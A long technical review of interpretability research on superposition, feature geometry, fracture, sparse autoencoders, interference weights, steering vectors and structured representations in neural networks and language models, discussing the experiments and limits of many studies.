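Polysemantic neurons can appear even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and others on such networks. The random starting weights sometimes tied several features to the same neuron, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

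These networks only reconstruct their inputs. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to compute the absolute values of many sparse features, using fewer neurons than features. The network learned to share neurons between features. When one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

Later experiments show that such sharing depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues review a series of studies in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The first network beat a simple baseline that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But its architecture had accidentally added a linear mixture of the features to the target, and without that mixture the advantage vanished. A network trained on the clean task with squared error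 computed only half the features, as the baseline does. A network trained with errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, spread each feature over five to seven neurons and computed all 100 at somewhat reduced strength. So although squared error is enough to make a network store features in superposition, it was not enough to make one compute in superposition in this task.

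### Features that occur together

The features in most of these experiments are independent, whereas in real text "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, kept the same kind of network but replaced the artificial features with words. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in a large sample of Wikipedia, excluding words like "the" and "of". Each input records which of these words occur in a block of 20 lines. The network has to compress this record, to 1,000 dimensions in one typical case, and then reconstruct it.

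Interference between independent features is noise, so a network does best to keep their directions apart. When features are correlated, interference can carry information: the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, so "December" helps restore "Christmas". When every month is present, as in a calendar, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. No two of the twelve directions are perpendicular, yet a linear readout explains 98% of the months' variance.

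Training is more likely to produce these arrangements when the network has few dimensions for its features or when training penalises large weights, which is called weight decay. Prieto and colleagues use a calculation to explain the effect of weight decay. Filtering out interference with a ReLU takes a direction of about unit length for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the data vary mostly along m combinations of features, a network can instead project onto those combinations, and the squared weights then add up to only m. In a network with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, and these models have similar clusters.

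The two ways of handling interference can coexist. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was good enough for 522 words, largely the most frequent ones, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU. With 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, a network with fewer than six dimensions placed them on a circle, one with six to ten placed them in opposite pairs, and one with twelve made them all perpendicular to each other.

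Correlation also makes the packing more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks that differ only in their random starting point. In each of several settings, it trains ten networks on the same classes and measures how similar the angles between pairs of classes are from one network to another. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, networks trained on uncorrelated inputs scored about 0.17, so their packing was close to arbitrary. Networks trained with correlations across all the inputs scored between 0.80 and 0.92. Someone who knows which features occur together could therefore predict much of the overlap, and perhaps correct for it.

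However, this kind of overlap has a serious drawback for a causal model. The network of Prieto and colleagues barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in "Beatles", because words that often appear nearby supplied the missing signal. This context improved the result in 81% of the passages that contain the word. Presenting a word alone resembles an intervention, since it sets one variable while cutting it off from the variables that normally accompany it. The network's code relies on correlations in the training data, so it fails when something breaks them. This problem goes beyond the noisy interference in the earlier experiments, because even a feature that is active alone may be unreadable.

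Prieto and colleagues also show that some orderly geometry does not depend on which features occur together. They trained a small network on pairs from the 1,000 largest US cities to predict the direction of one from the other, for example, that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared twice, so the network had no correlations between cities to learn from. It still learned their coordinates. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted where the others were, explaining 98% of the variance in their positions. When the researchers kept only the part of the representation that encoded the coordinates, removing over 90% of the dimensions, the network's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four directions.

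The network holds a small map and uses it. It learned the map because subtracting one city's coordinates from another's is the easiest way to solve the task, which suggests that a task can push a network towards the variables a world model needs. But these cities never move, and the experiment does not test how the network would respond if one did.

### Width and prediction error

If superposition lets a model represent more features than its width would otherwise allow, a wider model should have less interference between features and predict better. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) drew on this idea to try to explain why larger language models have lower loss. They used nearly the same toy network, with up to 10,240 features that occur at different frequencies, and controlled the degree of superposition through weight decay. Strong weight decay made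 the network drop rare features, while a reversed form, which pushes every feature's vector towards unit length, made it represent them all.

With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network has dropped, and how fast it falls as m grows depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). If frequencies follow some other pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

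With strong superposition, the loss falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. When feature j is active alone, it causes an error of about W_i·W_j in the reading for feature i. The loss depends on the square of this overlap, which averages about 1/m when many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions. In three sets of networks with very different frequency patterns, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. When a few features are far more common than the rest (α above about 1.5), the loss falls faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)).

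These results seem to conflict with those of Prieto and colleagues, because weight decay suppresses superposition in Liu, Liu and Gore's experiments but encourages a form of it in Prieto's. The results differ because the data do. Liu, Liu and Gore's features are independent, so each needs its own long vector, and for rare features the penalty on weights outweighs the benefit of representing them. Prieto and colleagues use correlated words, which can share directions and so need less weight in total.

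Liu and colleagues then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

with one C and one exponent a for all models, and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of family and text. The constants stand for whatever does not depend on size, such as the fact that nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would then remove about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width, where an exponent of 1 would remove half.

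The match is evidence that interference could matter for large models, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues connect the toy network to language models by treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examining only the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. That matrix has a row for each of more than 50,000 tokens and, in most of these models, at most a few thousand columns. If no row is close to zero, many rows must overlap, whatever the model has learned. The finding that these rows are in superposition is therefore not evidence about features in earlier layers, such as "this text is French" or the position of an object. The squared overlaps between rows shrink roughly as 1/m, but those between random directions would too, and the measurements were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

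Larger language models have more layers as well as greater width. In the models that Liu and colleagues cite, the number of parameters grows as about the 2.5th power of the width, so a curve that fits loss against width also fits loss against the number of parameters, with a different exponent. They acknowledge this and suggest that one part of the loss is due to width and another to depth, and that the two parts may fall at similar rates because designers increase width and depth together. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters. They also mention a rival model that predicts a loss of 1/m without superposition. In that model, many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, which average out. Liu and colleagues think this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

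Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports one interpretation of the final matrix but does not identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. A stronger test would change the interference while holding depth and parameter count fixed, and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount.

Even if the explanation is right, it concerns only prediction. Liu and colleagues conclude that encouraging superposition might make small models as good as larger ones. Doing so would fit more features into the same width, but the features would overlap more, which could make it harder to change one alone.

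### Two networks that draw the same skull

Superposition occurs when a network has too few dimensions for its features, and widening the network reduces it. Fracture, in which a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, might persist however large the network is. The main reason to take fracture seriously is Kumar and colleagues' comparison of two networks that produce the same picture of a skull, one evolved by selective breeding and the other trained.

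Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which shows that neuron's complete behaviour. This cannot be done for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs. Kumar and colleagues compare the skull picture to everything a language model can do, and a single pixel to one answer.

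The bred network comes from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 pictures at a time. Visitors picked the ones they liked, without setting out to breed a skull, and the site made small random changes to the networks behind those pictures to produce the next 15. Networks started small and occasionally gained neurons or connections.

For a fair comparison, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the bred network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation. They then replaced its weights with random numbers and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. Some setting of the trained network's weights therefore gives the tidy solution.

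In the bred network, most of the neurons' pictures are symmetric from an early layer onwards. Only 24 of them are distinct, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right halves match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. One weight in the bred network opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, but every such change in the trained network produced a meaningless distortion. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem without changing the fruit, while in the trained one, changing the apple's size also alters the stem. The disorder remained when the researchers trained standard networks that use only ReLUs.

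Pictures of neurons can mislead because they depend on how a network encodes its features as well as on what the features are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two networks compress the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons in unrelated random ways, they score about 0.09 on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher.

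The choice of axes does not explain the lack of symmetry in the skull network. Any weighted sum of symmetric pictures is also symmetric, so if a layer contained only symmetric parts, its pictures would be symmetric along any axes. Kumar and colleagues also tried the axes along which each layer's activations vary most, and the pictures became only slightly tidier. The evidence on whether eyes and mouth have separate parts is less decisive, because parts that are separate along one set of axes can look blended along another.

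The comparison shows that two networks can behave identically on every input yet be organised very differently inside, and that gradient descent does not automatically find the better organisation. Kumar and colleagues give a plausible reason. Picbreeder's visitors happened on symmetry dozens of generations into the skull's ancestry, long before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted directly to the final image and learned the two halves separately. In an older experiment, researchers ran the breeding algorithm without human visitors and gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, and the resulting networks were much more bloated than the originals. A single fixed goal may therefore do more harm than gradient descent itself.

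### From one picture to language models

Language models also learn many things together that people learn in order. For example, they encounter arithmetic and calculus in the same training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse. If so, a later improvement to either kind of arithmetic would not carry over to the other.

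But the skull experiment differs from language-model training in ways that could matter. The network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise to a new skull, and encoding the symmetry of skulls gave it no advantage. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible texts and has to handle new ones, which favours mechanisms that work in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might at some point learn symmetry, but they leave that experiment to others. They also note that transformers reuse weights in ways that simple layered networks do not, which could reduce fracture or make it worse.

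The weight sweeps also favour the bred network, because breeding selected for the property they measure and training on a fixed picture did not. Picbreeder produced new pictures by making small random changes to a network, and visitors kept the ones they liked. Over many generations, a network whose random changes yield sensible variations, such as a wink, will have more surviving descendants than one whose changes yield noise. The skull, butterfly and apple are also notable successes from a site with thousands of images. The finding that the trained network is disordered still stands, but the bred network is a demanding standard of comparison.

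The examples from language models are only suggestive. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list in all three trials, but failed in all three when asked to do the same with the words of a sentence. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of two separate mechanisms for one operation. But replacing "I" in "I am coming" with "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, and the model changed that word too. A single replacement mechanism competing with a strong tendency to write grammatically would produce the same error. Kumar and colleagues reasonably count this interference as entanglement, but it is not evidence of fracture.

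In another test, the model's image generator drew a man's hand with an extra thumb every time but never drew an ape's hand with one. It may have two procedures for drawing hands, or one that works less well on hands it has rarely seen. Wrong answers therefore don't prove that a mechanism is fractured, just as Kumar and colleagues argue that correct answers don't prove it is unified. GPT-4 no longer makes GPT-3's mistakes in adding up animals, but we can't tell from its answers whether it has merged several ways of adding into one or has more of them, covering more cases.

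Evidence from inside the models is stronger. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule about numbers near 40 and 50. This shows that the model does not use the method taught in school, but if several rough rules work together on every sum, they are not fractured in the sense of serving different contexts. More relevantly, Elhelo and colleagues found parts of a language model that support a fact in one format but not in others. However, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues reduced fracture in small image networks by adding a second network to the training, so gradient descent does not make fracture inevitable. These results make some fracture in language models likely, but they do not show that it is as pervasive as in the skull network.

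Kumar and colleagues predict that a fractured model can use many special-purpose mechanisms to handle tasks where training data are plentiful, but will be clumsy where data are sparse and it has to extend general principles. They consider this most damaging at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little to learn from.

Open problems in mathematics are a good test because nobody has written down their solutions. A model that proves a long-standing conjecture has to extend known principles beyond anything in its training data. If fracture generally prevented frontier models from doing this, such proofs should not occur, so each one is evidence against that general prediction.

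A narrower version of the claim could still be true despite such proofs. The training data lacks the solution to an open problem but contains related theorems and techniques, so its coverage of mathematics may be less sparse than it seems. A proof can also be checked, and one success is enough, so a model could fail many times before finding one. If this is right, fracture would appear as wasted effort, or as failure in fields with little written material and no quick way to check an answer. To test that, researchers would have to compare how many attempts or examples a model needs for equally hard problems in well-documented and poorly documented fields, then look inside the model to see whether duplicated mechanisms cause the difference.

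## Measurements in the residual streams of language models

Unlike with the small networks, researchers have no list of the correct features in a language model, so they have to discover the features and check them at the same time. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which also supplies much of the evidence that language models store features in superposition. The strength of that evidence depends on how the method works.

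### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They ran the model on a large body of text and recorded the residual stream halfway through its layers, which gave one vector x per token. An autoencoder processes each vector in two steps. First, an encoder computes a strength for every entry in a dictionary:

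f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i)

The vector e_i and the number b_i are learned. Because of the ReLU, entry i is active only when x points far enough along e_i. A decoder then rebuilds x from the active entries,

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of entry i and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖d_i‖

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs each vector from few entries. This term includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long.

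The autoencoder's loss contains no labels, so people or other language models work out afterwards what an entry responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. The loss also doesn't depend on how the language model uses the activation x. An autoencoder can therefore learn directions that describe the activations well but don't affect the model's predictions, and researchers need to edit activations to find out which directions do.

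### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

Many of these entries had a clear meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary prose. When the researchers fixed the bridge entry at ten times its maximum strength, the model described itself as the bridge.

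An entry for addition is more relevant to causal models. It was active on functions that add two numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and raised the addition entry to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum. The edit changed one variable, the operation, and the later layers computed the result. However, five times the maximum is far outside the normal range, and a single prompt reveals little about side effects.

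### More directions than dimensions

Anthropic has not published Sonnet's width, but twelve million directions cannot all be perpendicular in a stream with at most tens of thousands of coordinates. If each is the direction of a feature the model represents, the model must be using superposition.

The number of directions in a dictionary does not by itself establish superposition, because researchers choose the dictionary's size. Suppose a model represented the time of day as a point on a circle, in a plane of its own. A dictionary with 24 entries could give each hour a direction. It would then list 24 sparse, easily described features in two dimensions, although the model has only one variable there and ample room for it. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as the case where the directions of a network's features overlap and some decoder can still recover each feature. A dictionary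 provides candidates for such features, but further evidence is needed to show that the model has them.

Larger dictionaries do subdivide concepts in this way, which researchers call feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had entries for concepts missing from the smaller ones. It is unclear which of the three dictionaries, if any, matches the units Sonnet itself uses.

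The dictionaries also leave up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model might represent the others by combining more general features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The unexplained part is a problem for anyone who wants to set a variable, because editing the dictionary's entries doesn't change it and it may still carry the old value.

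Different training runs also produce different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 entries and were trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in dictionaries from different starts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as the list of features the model truly uses.

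Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a less discouraging account of the differences. The entries that reappear carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones matter little individually and respond mostly to rare words or spellings, but together they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do reappear. Two runs might describe the same plane by different pairs of directions, just as one can describe the positions of two blocks by r and b or by r + b and r − b. This instability is closer to the problem of mixed factors than to superposition, because the activations determine the plane but not which axes in it are the variables.

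### Dictionaries that stay near a random start

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The data had 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and the autoencoders' dictionaries were exactly the right size. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, similar to the figure for Sonnet. However, three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right directions, though the choice of training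 method can make a large difference to how many it finds.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on real activations. The restricted autoencoders started with random decoder directions, and each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction throughout training. Most of these tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

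| Test | Fully trained | Kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of verbal descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, a language model wrote a description of each entry, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the entry. In the editing test, the researchers tried, for instance, to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its knowledge that people in Paris speak French.

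These scores are strikingly close, but the restriction still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can be written as 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large by comparison.

Results for dictionaries with completely fixed random directions are more informative. These dictionaries explained 58% of the variance, and at one setting they detected concepts as well as trained dictionaries did, with both scoring 0.70. In editing they scored between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained ones. The editing score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. Relative to that baseline, fixed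 random directions gave roughly a third to a half of the improvement that trained ones did. Editing therefore separates learned directions from random ones more clearly than detection does, but some edits succeed even with untrained directions, so a moderate editing score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

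### Would a true list of features be recognisable?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask what dictionaries should look like if a true list of features exists. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K directions from a fixed list, and that the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of K features. They prove that the list is then essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer active entries per input, and a shorter dictionary must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

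They illustrate why with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for "pavement-and-tree" would save space in a small vocabulary. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker would need a second word meaning "without the pavement". The speaker would then have as many words as if "tree" and "pavement" were separate, and would need longer descriptions.

The theory implies that a small dictionary should contain the most common true features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59% of their features, while the axes along which each collection varies most had at most 15% in common, and usually none. The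 theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return, alongside its narrower versions, once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies such as geography and biological species.

These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, whose large dictionaries would contain many rare features. The results weaken the claim that dictionaries are arbitrary, but the tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. The same figures may not hold for the residual stream of a model that generates text. A unique list of features would also not necessarily be a list of causal variables. Such a list is the most economical description of the activations, and as Peng and colleagues note, no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together in the data. Someone who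 intervenes may want to separate such features.

### Interference in a trained model's weights

If a language model stores features in superposition, its weights should contain connections that serve no purpose and exist only because the features' directions overlap. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) identified such connections in a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters.

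The researchers began by calculating how strongly each part of the model acts on every other part through the residual stream. For example, the direct connection from the token "IN" to the token "utions" is the dot product of the vector that "IN" adds to the stream and the row of the final matrix that scores "utions". The vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives almost 17 million direct connections between tokens. Two matrices with about 2 million numbers in total determine all of these connections, so training cannot set each one separately. To include the MLP, the researchers replaced it with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to predict a block's output from its input. The expanded model had about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights.

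They gave these weights two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ · average over the text of Var_p(a)

Here a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to the scores of the possible next tokens, and Var_p is the variance of these amounts when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the score of a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of one half, the variance is 0.25 and the effectiveness on that input is 0.125. If the probability is one in a million, the effectiveness is about 0.0000005. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it only raises the scores of very improbable tokens. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful.

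In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the token "IN" should be followed by "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight remains because it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. The model still predicts "E", which gets a fairly high score from all three paths to the output but the top score from none of them. The top-scoring token is "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP.

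Across the whole model, a weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by only about 0.01 nats (the loss was about 3.33 nats when training ended), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each group of weights, the best weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

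This is some of the clearest evidence of interference in a trained language model, because it does not depend on having found the right features. Tokens are known in advance, and the harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" runs directly between two of them. The study also shows that training keeps the damage small. But removing interference still left a complex model. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, which would mean well over 100 million such weights in total. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that the computation would look simpler in terms of units such as languages or parts of speech.

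Both scores are averages over text like the training data. On such text, a harmful weight may have little effect only because other contributions outweigh it. An intervention that activates one feature without the features that usually occur with it could remove those contributions. Interference that does little harm in ordinary prediction could therefore do more when someone edits the model.

### How representations change with depth

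Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features in large models are spread over several layers, each of which adds part of the feature to the residual stream. They call this cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder trained on the stream at one layer receives the sum of the earlier contributions but not the later ones. Training a separate dictionary for each layer does not solve the problem, because the same feature then appears many times with nothing to connect the copies.

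A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder designed for this case. It reads the activations of several layers together and gives each feature a single strength, but a separate direction for every layer:

x̂(l) = c(l) + Σ_i f_i d_i(l)

If d_i(l) grows longer over several layers, those layers build up the feature jointly. If it then keeps its length, the feature persists. For example, the plural of "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet" could be a feature that persists in this way. The direction of d_i(l) may still change between layers, so a probe or an edit that works at one layer can fail at another. Crosscoders are trained for sparse reconstruction like other autoencoders, so they also have the problems of feature splitting and sensitivity to random initialization.

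The middle layers are usually the best place to look for a representation of what a text describes. Templeton and colleagues chose Sonnet's middle layer because they expected its features to be abstract. *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) reviews studies in which activations occupy the most dimensions in the early to middle layers, and linear probes detect high-level meaning better after that point. Haim and McNamee also measured three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that activations tended to occupy more dimensions when a text's words were in order than when they were shuffled.

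In the later layers, the stream represents the input less and the next token more. Haim and McNamee used prompts about, for instance, which month comes four months after March. They edited the stream at every layer to change either the input month or the answer. To change the input from March to June, they subtracted the average vector for "March" from the average for "June" and added the difference to the stream of the month token. To change the answer, they added a similar difference, calculated from prompts with different predicted months, to the stream of the last token. Editing the input worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and editing the answer worked mainly in the last third.

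The two edits apply to different tokens, so this result partly reflects the depth at which attention moves information about the month to the end of the prompt. In a further test on the last token alone, changing only the direction of its vector in the late layers was enough to change the answer, but changing only its length never did so. This is because, if normalisation is left out, doubling the vector's length doubles every token score that the final matrix produces, which makes the model more confident without changing which token comes first.

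A successful edit is evidence of a causal world model only if the later layers still have to compute its consequences. If someone replaces March with June in an early layer and the answer moves from July to October, the model has computed a consequence of the change. Pushing the last vector towards October in a late layer gives the same answer, but the model has not recalculated anything.

### Circles and steering vectors

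The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature has a direction, that the feature's strength scales the vector in that direction, and that features combine by addition. Each of these claims can be false while the others hold. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports an exception to the first. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year as points on another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute which day or month falls a given number of days or months after another.

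When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, neighbouring days are a seventh of a turn apart. Moving two days ahead, as from Monday to Wednesday, means rotating the point by two sevenths of a turn, and no single vector added to the residual stream does this for every starting day. The circle therefore contradicts the idea of one direction per feature, but a linear readout can still identify the day, because the projection onto Wednesday's direction is largest when the point is at Wednesday. Setting the day requires knowing the shape, because pushing the point further along Wednesday's direction takes it off the circle.

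Uncertainty about the day is harder to represent on a circle. The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday lies in Tuesday's direction from the centre, at 62% of the distance to the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which disputes that weekdays form a ring, examines this case in Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves".

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the other two claims. He used gradient descent to find steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. One vector made a model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, at each of four strengths. He also found two vectors that each produced one task but whose sum produced an unrelated third. He argues from these results that changing a vector's strength need not simply scale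 its effect, and that adding vectors need not combine their meanings.

One could object that these vectors are artificial because Hewitt optimised them to behave this way. He replies that nobody has defined what makes a steering vector natural, and that there is no better reason to apply the term to the averages and autoencoder directions other researchers use. He adds that some directions may still be truly linear.

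There is another reason for caution, which does not depend on what counts as natural. Both effects can occur in a model that stores its features exactly as the hypothesis describes. Suppose three tasks have perpendicular feature directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the model performs a task when its reading exceeds 0.75. The vectors

v₁ = w₁ − w₂ + ½w₃ and v₂ = w₂ − w₁ + ½w₃

then trigger the first and second task respectively, but their sum is w₃, which triggers only the third. Similarly, if tasks compete and the highest score wins, one vector can favour different tasks at different strengths. With scores of s, 2s − 2 and 3s − 6 at strength s, the first task wins at s = 1, the second at s = 3 and the third at s = 5.

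Hewitt's experiments show that a steering vector's effect is not enough to identify the vector with a feature, and that a vector tested at one strength may have a different effect at another. They do not show that models store features non-linearly. Mueller and colleagues found that their paired edits added up almost perfectly, but Hewitt's results suggest that this may not hold for other edits. Researchers who want to cancel side effects this way therefore have to check additivity for each new set of edits.

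### Roles and fillers

Plain addition has a more basic problem with sentences. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. It treats a structure as a set of *fillers*, such as "cats", each in a *role*, such as "subject". Each filler has a vector f and each role a vector r, and multiplying every number in f by every number in r gives a table, f ⊗ r, that represents the pair. The representation of the whole is

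h ≈ W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where the sum covers all the pairs, and W and b turn the resulting table into a vector of the right width. If "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1), then "cats chase dogs" gives a table with ones at the top left and bottom right (ignoring the verb). "Dogs chase cats" puts them in the other two corners. After W has mixed the entries, every coordinate of h may depend on every word, but the pairs remain separate terms in a sum.

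McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's vectors for the variable part of the prompt with the formula's output at every layer. The model's average accuracy fell by no more than 2.36 percentage points on any task. A version of the formula that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse.

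They also edited individual pairs by subtracting one term and adding another. Replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could move "polite" to the economists, and edits of this type succeeded 98% of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. To change a word, they often had to edit only that word's own stream. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless they also edited the streams of other tokens, so information about structure is spread more widely than information about identity.

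The researchers also tested whether models combine words and positions systematically or have a separate feature for each pair, such as "cats as subject". In seven language models, they fitted the formula to the vectors for full stops, which hold information about the whole preceding sentence or list, while leaving out certain combinations of word and position. The formula predicted the missing combinations substantially better than chance, so the models must combine words and positions systematically.

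These representations are entangled in the same sense as polysemantic neurons, because single coordinates blend many things. But the blend follows a rule, and someone who knows the rule can change one part without changing the rest. A decoder trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the full-stop vectors was more accurate when given the formula's output than when given the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models implement the structure with some noise, which may come partly from interference.

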